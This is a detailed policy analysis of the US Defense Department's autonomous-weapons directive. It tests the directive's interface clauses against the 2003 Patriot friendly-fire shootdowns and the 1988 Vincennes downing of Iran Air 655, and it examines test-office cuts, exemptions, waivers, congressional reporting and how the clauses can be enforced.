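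GAO also found in December 2025 that the policies for major weapon programs, and for a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, largely left out collecting user feedback throughout testing. This is a serious gap for interfaces, because a team that first hears from ordinary crews in the operational test will discover a bad display when it is expensive to fix. A month earlier, the Secretary had ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, which may eventually change the manual.

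### A smaller test office

The military services run their own operational tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, oversees these tests and approves the test plans for major programs. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions."

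That is a cut of about half. Other accounts put it at about three-quarters, mostly because they count different things. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* compares authorized civilian positions, which fell from 126 to 30. Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the staffing cut at about 74 percent and the budget cut at almost 80 percent. The test office also lost outside help. CBS News obtained a letter in which the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization, told staff that the Pentagon had terminated all of the institute's work for the test office.

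GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors as writing that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight."

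The office now oversees fewer weapons as well. In August 2025 it removed nearly 100 of the 251 programs on its oversight list, according to an October letter from Senator Warren's office. By February 2026, Defense News reports, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programs. Staff at the testing office warned that the services could use the middle tier and other fast routes to avoid operational tests that the law requires. The Pentagon might use one of these routes for a counter-drone battery it wants quickly.

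A service's own testers can still test an interface well, for example by recruiting 60 operators, planting mistakes and reporting both error rates. But outside scrutiny is weaker. A report of "300 trials, no misreadings" looks impressive, and a reviewer with too many programs to review or no background in human factors may not ask how many people took part.

Congress has objected to the cuts but has not reversed them. In January 2026 lawmakers attached a statement of strong support for the office to a defense spending bill, but Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026) reports that the statement was not legally binding. In August 2026 Senator Warren's office was still pressing the Pentagon about the reduction to 30 civilian positions.

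## Applying the clauses to the Patriot and Aegis accidents

US crews have misunderstood their weapons in combat, so the interface clauses can be checked against known faults. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Navy's Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The directive did not exist at the time, but its interface clauses now cover weapons like these, even though many defensive systems are exempt from senior review.

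### The Tornado

Like the imaginary missile battery, a Patriot battery can either wait for an operator's approval (semi-automatic mode) or fire unless stopped (automatic mode).

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a Tornado began descending toward its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), got no reply, and fired.

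The computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado's track met them. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. The summary does not mention any on-screen indication of how easily a friendly aircraft could produce that symbol.

It is less clear how much the crew decided. According to the British summary, the crew chose to launch. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol during the war was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The crew could have prevented the shot in either mode, but only if they had a reason to doubt the symbol.

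The Patriot crew had few reasons to doubt the system's classification of the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighboring battery's radio and lacked a full picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an identification friend or foe (IFF) mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado should still have answered in the encrypted Mode 4, but its IFF had failed, probably because of a power supply fault.

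The clearest interface fault that the British investigators found was in the Tornado, where some power failures in the IFF system might not trigger a cockpit warning. Crews had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that their IFF had failed.

### The F/A-18

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defense systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how a precaution taken after the first accident contributed to the second. By his account, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the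 first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. In either case, a line on the screen reading "System will fire when a launcher is ready" might have helped. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

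He traces the problem to the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The mode gave operators few "decision leverage points," or places where they could influence an engagement under way. This suited Safeguard, but Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles.

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties but only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew that had learned to trust the software would have little reason to expect so many false warnings.

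### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield the Iranian military shared with airlines, and headed toward the ship. The ship's missiles hit the plane seven minutes after takeoff. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat.

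Aegis tracked the airliner's altitude correctly throughout, but the 42-inch-square screens on which Captain Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle could not show altitude in real time. To see it, they had to look at a smaller read-out on a console, which gave the altitude of a selected track as a number.

Rogers relied on his crew's reports instead. In the last half minute before he decided, an operator announced over the ship's internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air warfare adviser passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him. The ship's data tapes later showed that the airliner had been climbing. The table compares the tapes with what three crew members remembered.

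| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The man who remembered 7,800 feet told investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." A colleague recalled the same figure. The investigators concluded that it probably came from the Aegis system, which recorded that altitude for the airliner only 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the plane fell toward the water.

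The mistake about identity began with a separate IFF read-out used by the operator responsible for identification. Civilian aircraft answer IFF queries in Mode III, while military aircraft can also use Mode II. The main Aegis computer held only a Mode III reply from the airliner. The separate read-out showed replies from a chosen area, which did not move with the aircraft the operator had selected. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but did not move the read-out's area from the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A Mode II reply appeared, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters.

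One operator announced a possible F-14, and another put that label on the large screen. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the label was a person's guess, but it appeared beside accurate radar data. The screen also showed the 20-mile-wide civilian airway as a single line. The airliner was well inside the airway, but Rogers considered it suspicious that the plane was about three miles from the centerline.

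Better displays alone might not have prevented the accident. A Navy medical team thought that the operator who reported a descent had become convinced he was tracking an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which is known as "scenario fulfillment". His own read-out would have shown the altitude rising. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat, but the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

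### The scores

The table scores both systems against the clauses in their 2023 wording.

| Clause | Patriot, 2003 | Aegis on the Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Readily understandable to trained operators | **Arguable.** The tactical director misjudged what "ready" would do, but he may have forgotten something he knew | **Arguable.** The consoles gave the right altitude, but the large screens left it out |
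| Transparent feedback on system status | **Arguable.** The crew saw the classification and the missing IFF reply, but apparently not how broad the criteria were | **Not met.** The IFF read-out could show a reply that did not come from the selected aircraft |
| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | **Not met.** A step that sounded like preparation started automatic fire | **Met.** The missiles launched only after the captain turned a key, and he had already held fire once |

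Half of the scores are arguable, partly because there is little public evidence about Patriot's displays. Neither Hawley nor the British summary describes what the battalion's console showed about the batteries' firing mode, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. If the screen showed in plain words that a ready launcher would fire, Patriot's first score should be "met," and the F/A-18 accident looks more like a training failure.

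The missing altitude on the Vincennes's screens is probably the best known of the six faults, but it fits the clauses badly. A target's altitude is not "system status" in the ordinary sense, and it isn't a function that anyone can switch on or off. That leaves the first clause, but a designer could reply that a screen can be easy to understand without showing altitude. The better argument is that the omission works against the purpose stated at the start of the sentence, because an officer who cannot see whether an aircraft is climbing is poorly placed to make an "informed" decision about shooting at it.

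The second Aegis score would also be arguable under the 2012 wording, which called for "traceable" feedback. Investigators could replay the radar data second by second, along with many operators' button presses. But they could not extract data from the large-screen display system, so they never established what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles.

### Faults the clauses don't reach

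Most of the faults that investigators found were not in the displays.

| Kind of fault | Patriot | Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Display or control | Readying a launcher could fire it | No altitude on the large screens; IFF read-out did not follow the selected aircraft |
| Classification rules | Missile criteria too broad for Iraq | Crew gave too much weight to a single IFF reply |
| Training and crew | Little practice at spotting false alarms | Inexperienced air warfare coordinator; adviser did not check the altitude |
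| Doctrine | Engage early and trust the system | Unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas started out as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| Missing or broken equipment | Communications suite in transit; no Mode 1 codes; Tornado's IFF failed | No fighter on hand to identify the airliner by sight |

Other parts of the directive, such as the requirements for realistic testing and adequate training, deal with some of these. The interface clauses directly address only the first row, but good feedback can make other faults less dangerous. A warning on the Patriot screen that the Mode 1 codes were missing would clearly have been feedback on system status, and the crew would have known from it that the lack of a reply was weaker evidence of a hostile target than usual.

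A real display fault may also have made little difference to the outcome. Two senior officers who reviewed the Vincennes investigation disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the captain still had an unidentified aircraft coming toward him and almost no time. Crowe still wanted the Navy to look into showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

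### Would a peacetime review have caught them?

The investigators' recommendations match the clauses fairly well. After the Vincennes accident, the Department of Defense's investigators asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to look for a way to make the IFF read-out follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays. The Defense Science Board said that Patriot operators needed more control, which would require new software, displays and training. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, used both systems as examples of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to disasters. The clauses therefore point reviewers toward real faults. For example, a team that applied the third one carefully would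 have had to consider what happens when someone readies a launcher in automatic mode.

Both systems would probably still have passed review, because reviewers who had seen only successful exercises were unlikely to be stricter than Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes investigation. Fogarty had the tapes and knew that 290 people were dead, but he concluded that the Aegis system's performance was "excellent" and that it "functioned as designed." When his findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the crew.

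Reviewers would also have had good results to look at. The Vincennes had top readiness ratings when it deployed. Less than two months before the accident, its crew had practiced picking out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic near a base in the Philippines. Fogarty observed that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean. In that setting, a reviewer might reasonably have thought that a number on a console was enough.

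US Central Command's investigators similarly found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story.

Hawley writes that for roughly 20 years automated air defenses such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control," which nobody clearly defined. In his experience the requirement had little effect on their design or use, because officials considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station." The law he cites is a loose precedent, since it covers defenses against strategic missiles early in flight and requires an "affirmative human decision." The directive's interface clauses are more specific than "positive human control," but an official could declare a console "readily understandable" just as easily.

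### Scoring with hindsight

A display's fault is much easier to find after an accident, when it is clear which information mattered. During those minutes Rogers was also dealing with the gunboats, a jammed gun, an Iranian patrol plane and a turn so sharp that books fell off the desks. Altitude was one of many things his screens might have shown more prominently. Almost any complicated display leaves something out, and after an accident the omission can look like a violation.

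Judging a design only by its accidents also hides what it did well. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defense in 2003 a "substantial success" because the crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Caution also carried risks for Rogers. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, and an extra confirmation step that would have saved Flight 655 might have led to the loss of a ship on another day.

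Hawley found the same bias in how the Army treated the tactical director. A board of inquiry recommended reprimanding him for not calling off the engagement after launch, when it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Blaming the console instead could be just as unfair to its designer.

It is fairer to ask what people knew beforehand, and with Patriot they knew a great deal. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automated air defense and urged Army developers to be cautious with the automatic mode, without success. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot." Operational tests before the war had produced similar incidents. The Defense Science Board also reported that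 Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

So Patriot's bad scores don't depend on hindsight. But its history suggests that the clauses alone would not have helped much, because the Army already had the warnings and kept using the automatic mode. The Army made changes after 2003, such as teaching trainees how to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

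There is less evidence of advance warning in the Vincennes case. Anyone could have noticed that the large screens did not show altitude, but few people would have called it a fault before July 1988. To reject the design in advance, a reviewer would have had to ask a more specific question than whether the display was readily understandable, such as whether the officer who gives the order to fire can see if an aircraft is climbing.

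## Who reviews the interface, and which weapons escape review

Every weapon the directive covers must meet the interface clauses, but senior Pentagon officials must review the interfaces of only some of them. A semi-autonomous missile, for example, must have an understandable console, but no under secretary has to review that console before troops use it. Patriot and Aegis usually don't need senior review either. Breaking Defense gives their automatic modes as examples of the defenses against sudden or massed attacks that both versions of the directive exempt.

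| Weapon | Do the interface clauses apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| Operator-supervised defense of a base or crewed ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon that searches for targets to attack | Yes | Yes, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver |
| Software that is not part of a weapon system | No | No |

### Finding an exemption

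The 2023 directive includes a one-page flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A program office can skip the review and follow ordinary acquisition rules if an earlier senior approval already covers the weapon, or if the weapon belongs to one of four exempt classes:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets
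- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel
- autonomous weapons that use only nonlethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, new in 2023, is looser than the one for bases and crewed ships because it does not limit the weapon to local defense or to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without the cannon having gone through senior review, provided it didn't target humans, although tanks usually have humans inside. An operator would still have to be able to stop the cannon in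 time, so the exemption depends on a working interface that no senior official has to check.

Department of Defense acquisition guidance must require program offices to document why a weapon is exempt from review, before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive does not specify who decides that a weapon is exempt, and it does not require a second opinion.

### Two approvals and a working group

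A weapon that fits no exemption needs approval twice, from three officials each time.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify about the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Nothing by name, only that the design has the capabilities needed for appropriate human judgment |
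| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | That demonstrations have shown the interface, training and doctrine to allow appropriate human judgment, and that the design and interface meet the three clauses |

All three officials must approve a weapon. The request goes to the under secretary for policy through the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz led at the time of the 2023 update.

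For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. By then the engineers may have sketched most of the console, and a reviewer could ask to see the sketches.

Testing comes between the two approvals, and the directive requires it whichever acquisition route the program takes. Calling the weapon a prototype is not an easy way to avoid the second approval, because "fielding" covers any operational use, including that of prototypes, though not tests, exercises or experiments.

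Emmons (2023), in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*, wrote that the update left the approval criteria unchanged, which is roughly true of the interface items but not of the whole list. The 2012 directive had 11 items across the two reviews, and the 2023 version has 14. The additions cover risks to people and objects that are not targets, and consistency with the department's AI principles at both stages. Reviewers now also have to verify that the department can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Quick reprogramming is valuable, but it can change how the weapon behaves after a crew has trained on it.

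The under secretaries are unlikely to operate the interface themselves. The 2023 directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support them at both reviews. Its members come from the policy, acquisition and research offices, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff. The under secretary for policy picks the chair. The group does not vote on whether a weapon goes ahead, but it can tell a military service whether a weapon needs senior review and help with problems that the reviewers might raise. It gives this advice on request, so an office that is confident that its weapon is exempt never has to contact the group.

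Kallenborn thought the group's usefulness would depend heavily on who sat on it. Its membership is not especially promising for reviewing interfaces, since it leaves out the under secretary for personnel and readiness, who oversees training policy for these weapons, and reserves no seat for a human factors specialist. The operational test office, the member most likely to ask how many operators took part in a trial, has lost much of its staff.

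### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need." Any of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews, or the vice chairman, can request a waiver. The 2012 version joined the list of eligible officials with "and" instead of "or," which suggests they had to make the request together. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

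The waiver covers only the two required approvals and the section of the directive that contains the checklists. It does not cover the interface clauses, the testing rules, the certification of operators' training or the general rule on human judgment, which are in other sections. If a commander wants a new loitering munition within six weeks and the deputy secretary grants a waiver, the service still has to give the weapon an understandable display and test it. But no under secretary has to verify that the service did so, and six weeks is little time to train and test 60 operators.

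The 2012 directive expressly excluded legal review from the waiver, but the 2023 version dropped those words. Since the checklists include a legal review, the deputy secretary can apparently now excuse the senior officials from verifying that one took place. The waiver does not affect the military services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews.

The directive does not define "urgent military need" or limit how long a waiver lasts. An expiry date would be an obvious safeguard for a weapon wanted for a single operation.

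### A supervised gun that defends a base

A gun with a supervised automatic mode that protects a base from rockets and drones would be exempt from the directive's review, because the base has people in it, the targets are materiel, and the attacks leave little time to respond. Its console would go through the service's ordinary acquisition process.

The exemption would no longer apply if the service wanted the automatic mode to fire at people climbing the fence. It also wouldn't apply if the gun guarded an empty depot, since the directive exempts the defense of installations "with personnel."

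The 2023 exemption for networked defenses makes it harder to classify a gun that is miles from its operator. Breaking Defense concluded that if the network fails and nobody is on site, such a weapon may still fire. Firing could save the base if the enemy jams the link before an attack, or kill a friendly pilot if the software makes a mistake.

The directive's definitions suggest a stricter answer. Operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon in time even "in the event of a weapon system failure," and the glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. A gun that keeps firing after its only operator loses the link doesn't seem to fit that definition, so it should not get the exemption. The service could fix this by making the gun hold fire when the link drops, or by posting someone beside it with a switch. Neither the exemption nor the flowchart mentions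 lost links, so a program office could easily miss the problem.

### A loitering munition that picks its own targets

The second weapon hunts air defense radars, much like the Harpy. No operator picks the individual radar, the weapon does not defend anything, and it explodes, so no exemption applies. It needs both reviews unless an earlier approval covers it.

Before development, the program office must show that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, account for the risk to everything else in the area, and provide test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, it must show how the finished munition performed, including whether the people who plan and launch attacks understood their screens. If any of the three officials refuses, the flowchart ends at "Do not develop or field the system."

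If the officials approve the munition for use against radars in a desert and the service later wants it to attack trucks near towns, the munition needs both reviews again, because the targets and surroundings differ substantially from those in the approval. Major changes to its algorithms, its missions or the expected enemy countermeasures can also require repeating both reviews.

A new display is not on that list. A service could replace the planning screen with a completely different one and keep the weapon's approval without senior officials reviewing the new screen, as long as the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings and countermeasures stayed much the same. The interface clauses would still apply to the new screen, and the directive requires suitable testing of changes made after the first operational test.

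### When doctrine decides the category

The same service could avoid senior review without changing the munition's hardware by adopting a rule that an operator picks every target and then classifying the munition as semi-autonomous. Just Security made this criticism in July 2026, writing that militaries field some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone." Anduril's Altius drones are its main American example.

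Weapons can be used in ways their labels don't describe, and the Turkish Kargu-2 drone may be an example. Its maker, STM, says that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report on Libya's civil war described the drone's possible use against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. If the analysts are right, an official who had read only the manual would have misclassified the drone.

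Still, the directive relies on doctrine deliberately. Its glossary counts certain homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they depend on "tactics, techniques, and procedures" to keep the wrong targets out of the seeker's view. A rule based only on what hardware can do might require the under secretaries to review many ordinary missiles. As a safeguard in the field, combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without senior approval.

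This safeguard works better for some designs than for others. If turning on the autonomous mode requires new software from the manufacturer, a crew is unlikely to do it during a battle. If the mode is in a menu and only the handbook forbids it, a crew that is losing its data link will be strongly tempted to use it. The crew might have no training in that mode, and no senior official would have examined the console. The directive treats both designs alike. A more sensible rule would exempt a weapon like this only if its operators cannot turn on the autonomous mode themselves.

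### Software that recommends strikes

The third case is a program that combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, then gives an officer a ranked list of targets. The officer approves a strike, and a separate weapon carries it out.

This program doesn't need senior review, because a person selects the targets. The interface clauses might still apply, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes cueing possible targets to operators and ranking the ones they select. If the program is part of a weapon system, its screen must meet the three clauses. If it is a separate planning tool, the directive does not apply, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems." The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's general dictionary of military terms and has no test for software that serves many weapons at once.

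CSIS argues that people still interpret the definition of an autonomous weapon system in terms of the "effector," the drone or munition that delivers the force, while software increasingly selects the targets. It cites the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence program that the deputy secretary made a program of record in March 2026. CSIS would extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security similarly says it is unclear how the directive's categories would apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

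CSIS's definition would not by itself send the officer's target list to senior review, because a person still approves each strike. It would require review of a later version that sent orders straight to the drones. CSIS's broader proposal, to bring any agent whose actions can lead to a kill within the directive's scope, would have a more immediate benefit, because the interface clauses would then clearly cover the officer's screen. This seems worth doing even if senior review stays as it is, since a confusing target list can cause an unintended engagement even if the drone's own console is perfect.

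A practical objection is that "can lead to a kill" could cover a great deal of software, including weather forecasts and maps. The department would have to narrow the category, perhaps to programs that name or rank individual targets.

### The department's case

Pentagon officials have never presented senior review as a ban. The Department of Defense's account of the 2023 update says the changes clarify which weapons need the additional review. Outside experts mostly agreed. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to ask, and that the new version was "putting in place the mechanics." Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it allowed commanders and project managers to go ahead, because they could now see which criteria they had to meet.

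Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. She said the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" because it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons as long as the country follows existing law and ethical principles.

Wareham is right that the procedure doesn't rule out any kind of weapon, but a clear procedure may still be better for interfaces than an obscure one. If nobody knows how to get a weapon approved, program offices will design weapons that don't need the review, and the under secretaries will never examine their interfaces. If offices can realistically pass the review, they might submit more weapons, and each would then need evidence that its operators understand it. The department has not disclosed how many weapons have gone through the process since 2023, so it is unclear whether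 this has happened.

### What is publicly known about reviews

The public record consists mostly of short answers to reporters.

| Date | What officials said |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The department had not required any weapon to undergo senior review |
| 2022 | No part of the department had yet triggered the complete review |
| August 2023 | The department had started the process, but the details were not unclassified |
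| September 2023 | The department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon |

Horowitz gave the 2022 answer at a conference, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The 2023 answers come from DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The August speaker, an unnamed senior expert on autonomy and AI, also said that officials were putting the new version's rigor into practice. When DefenseScoop asked whether silence was now official policy, a spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no explicit reason for the silence.

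The public count of completed reviews was zero in 2022, and there has been no public count since. The department also has not disclosed how many weapons its officials have refused or how many waivers the deputy secretary has granted. Breaking Defense noted that the 2019 statement could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that require a review or that any that did had received a waiver. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

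The department may have a good reason to keep the names of reviewed weapons secret, since announcing that a missile passed senior review would reveal to an enemy that the missile can choose its own targets. Yearly totals would reveal much less and would help the public judge whether the review ever blocks a weapon.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress used the defense act for fiscal year 2024 to require the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The committees should therefore learn of the revision that the White House ordered in June 2026 even if the department never publishes it.

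The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 required an annual report through 2029, with the first due by December 31, 2025. The report has to list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those with waivers, and those under review, with dates for the approvals and waivers (DefenseScoop, 2024). It can be unclassified with a classified annex, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The act for fiscal year 2026 added legal reviews to the report and required the department to notify Congress of waivers. The notice is due within 30 days after a waiver and has to identify the weapon, the rationale and the duration, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

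These reports should make it hard to hide a waiver from the committees, but they are less useful for judging interfaces. DefenseScoop's description of the reports does not mention refusals, so if a weapon disappeared from the list of pending reviews, the committees might not know whether officials had rejected it or the service had canceled it. The list also omits weapons that never needed senior approval, including most defensive systems with a fast automatic mode that the crew has only seconds to stop.

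The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill could fill part of that gap. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would write the existing review process into law and create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the repository included exempt weapons, it could reveal a misleading display before it caused a death. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

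## Who can enforce the interface clauses

Directive 3000.09 sets no penalty for a bad interface. If a service fields a console that its crews misread, enforcement depends on someone who learns of the problem and has the power to act. That could be the officials above the program office, the contracting officer, the inspector general, Congress or the courts. The department's own leaders have the strongest powers, but they are often the people who want the weapon.

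### The chain of command

The directive rests on the Secretary of Defense's legal "authority, direction, and control" over the department, so everyone in it must follow the directive as they would any other order from the secretary. The deputy secretary can halt a program, withhold its funding or replace its manager without a court's permission or evidence from an accident.

Criminal punishment is possible in theory but seems very unlikely. The Uniform Code of Military Justice allows a court-martial for service members who disobey a general order or neglect a duty. But regulations that give only general guidance may not count as such orders, and the directive assigns the duty to design understandable interfaces mainly to the secretaries of the military departments, who are civilians outside the code. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular officer had taken on that duty, and that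 "readily understandable" was precise enough for the officer to know what would violate it.

Ordinary discipline is more likely, but operators may face it before designers do. After the Patriot system shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, a board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. There is no public sign that the Army disciplined anyone for keeping the automatic mode after the earlier warnings.

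Senior leaders also set the priorities that program managers respond to. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a January speech in which Secretary Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." Program managers who hear that will probably worry more about delivering a console late than about whether it confuses its operators.

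### The contracting officer

The clauses bind the company that makes a console only through its contract, so the contracting officer, who signs and administers that contract, has the most direct power over the company. Under the usual terms of a fixed-price contract, the officer can reject a console that doesn't meet the specification, make the company fix it at its own expense, or accept it for a lower price. In serious cases, the officer can end the contract for default.

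If a company knowingly bills the government for a console that fails its specification, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the fraud can file the suit and receive a share of the money.

These powers depend on what the contract requires. If it prohibits launches more than 0.5 second after the operator of the drone battery presses hold-fire, and tests show launches after 0.9 second, the contracting officer can reject the console. If the contract requires only "a clear hold-fire procedure," the company will argue that its procedure is clear. Courts generally read an ambiguous term against its drafter, here the government, as long as the company's reading is reasonable and the ambiguity wasn't obvious from the start.

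A contract might also omit the interface clauses. Under a rule from *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), courts read some mandatory clauses from the procurement regulations into contracts that leave them out. They probably wouldn't read in the interface requirements of Directive 3000.09, because the directive is not a procurement regulation and prescribes no contract clause.

The government's remedies also depend on the type of contract. Many development contracts reimburse the company's costs, so the government usually pays for a redesign even when the first design was poor. The department buys many prototypes through agreements called "other transactions," which fall outside most procurement rules, so the remedies are mainly the ones the parties wrote into the agreement.

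The contracting officer also has less power after the government accepts the goods. Unless there is a warranty, the government can then usually hold the contractor responsible only for hidden defects, fraud or mistakes so gross that they amount to fraud. A mode label in tiny type is not a hidden defect, because whoever accepted the console could have seen it. If a program office tests the display with ordinary crews only after acceptance, it may have to pay to correct such problems itself.

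### The inspector general and GAO

The department's inspector general can demand records, interview staff and publish findings, but cannot order anyone to redesign a display. The Secretary can stop an investigation that touches on sensitive operations or intelligence, but Congress must be notified. The president can remove the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025.

In a recent evaluation, for example, the department's inspector general's office (DoD OIG) found that the chief AI office was overdue in writing its AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. The missing policy had caused confusion over which office was responsible for what. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a document exists, but to check the interface clauses, an inspector would have to find out how many operators took part in a test and what they misunderstood.

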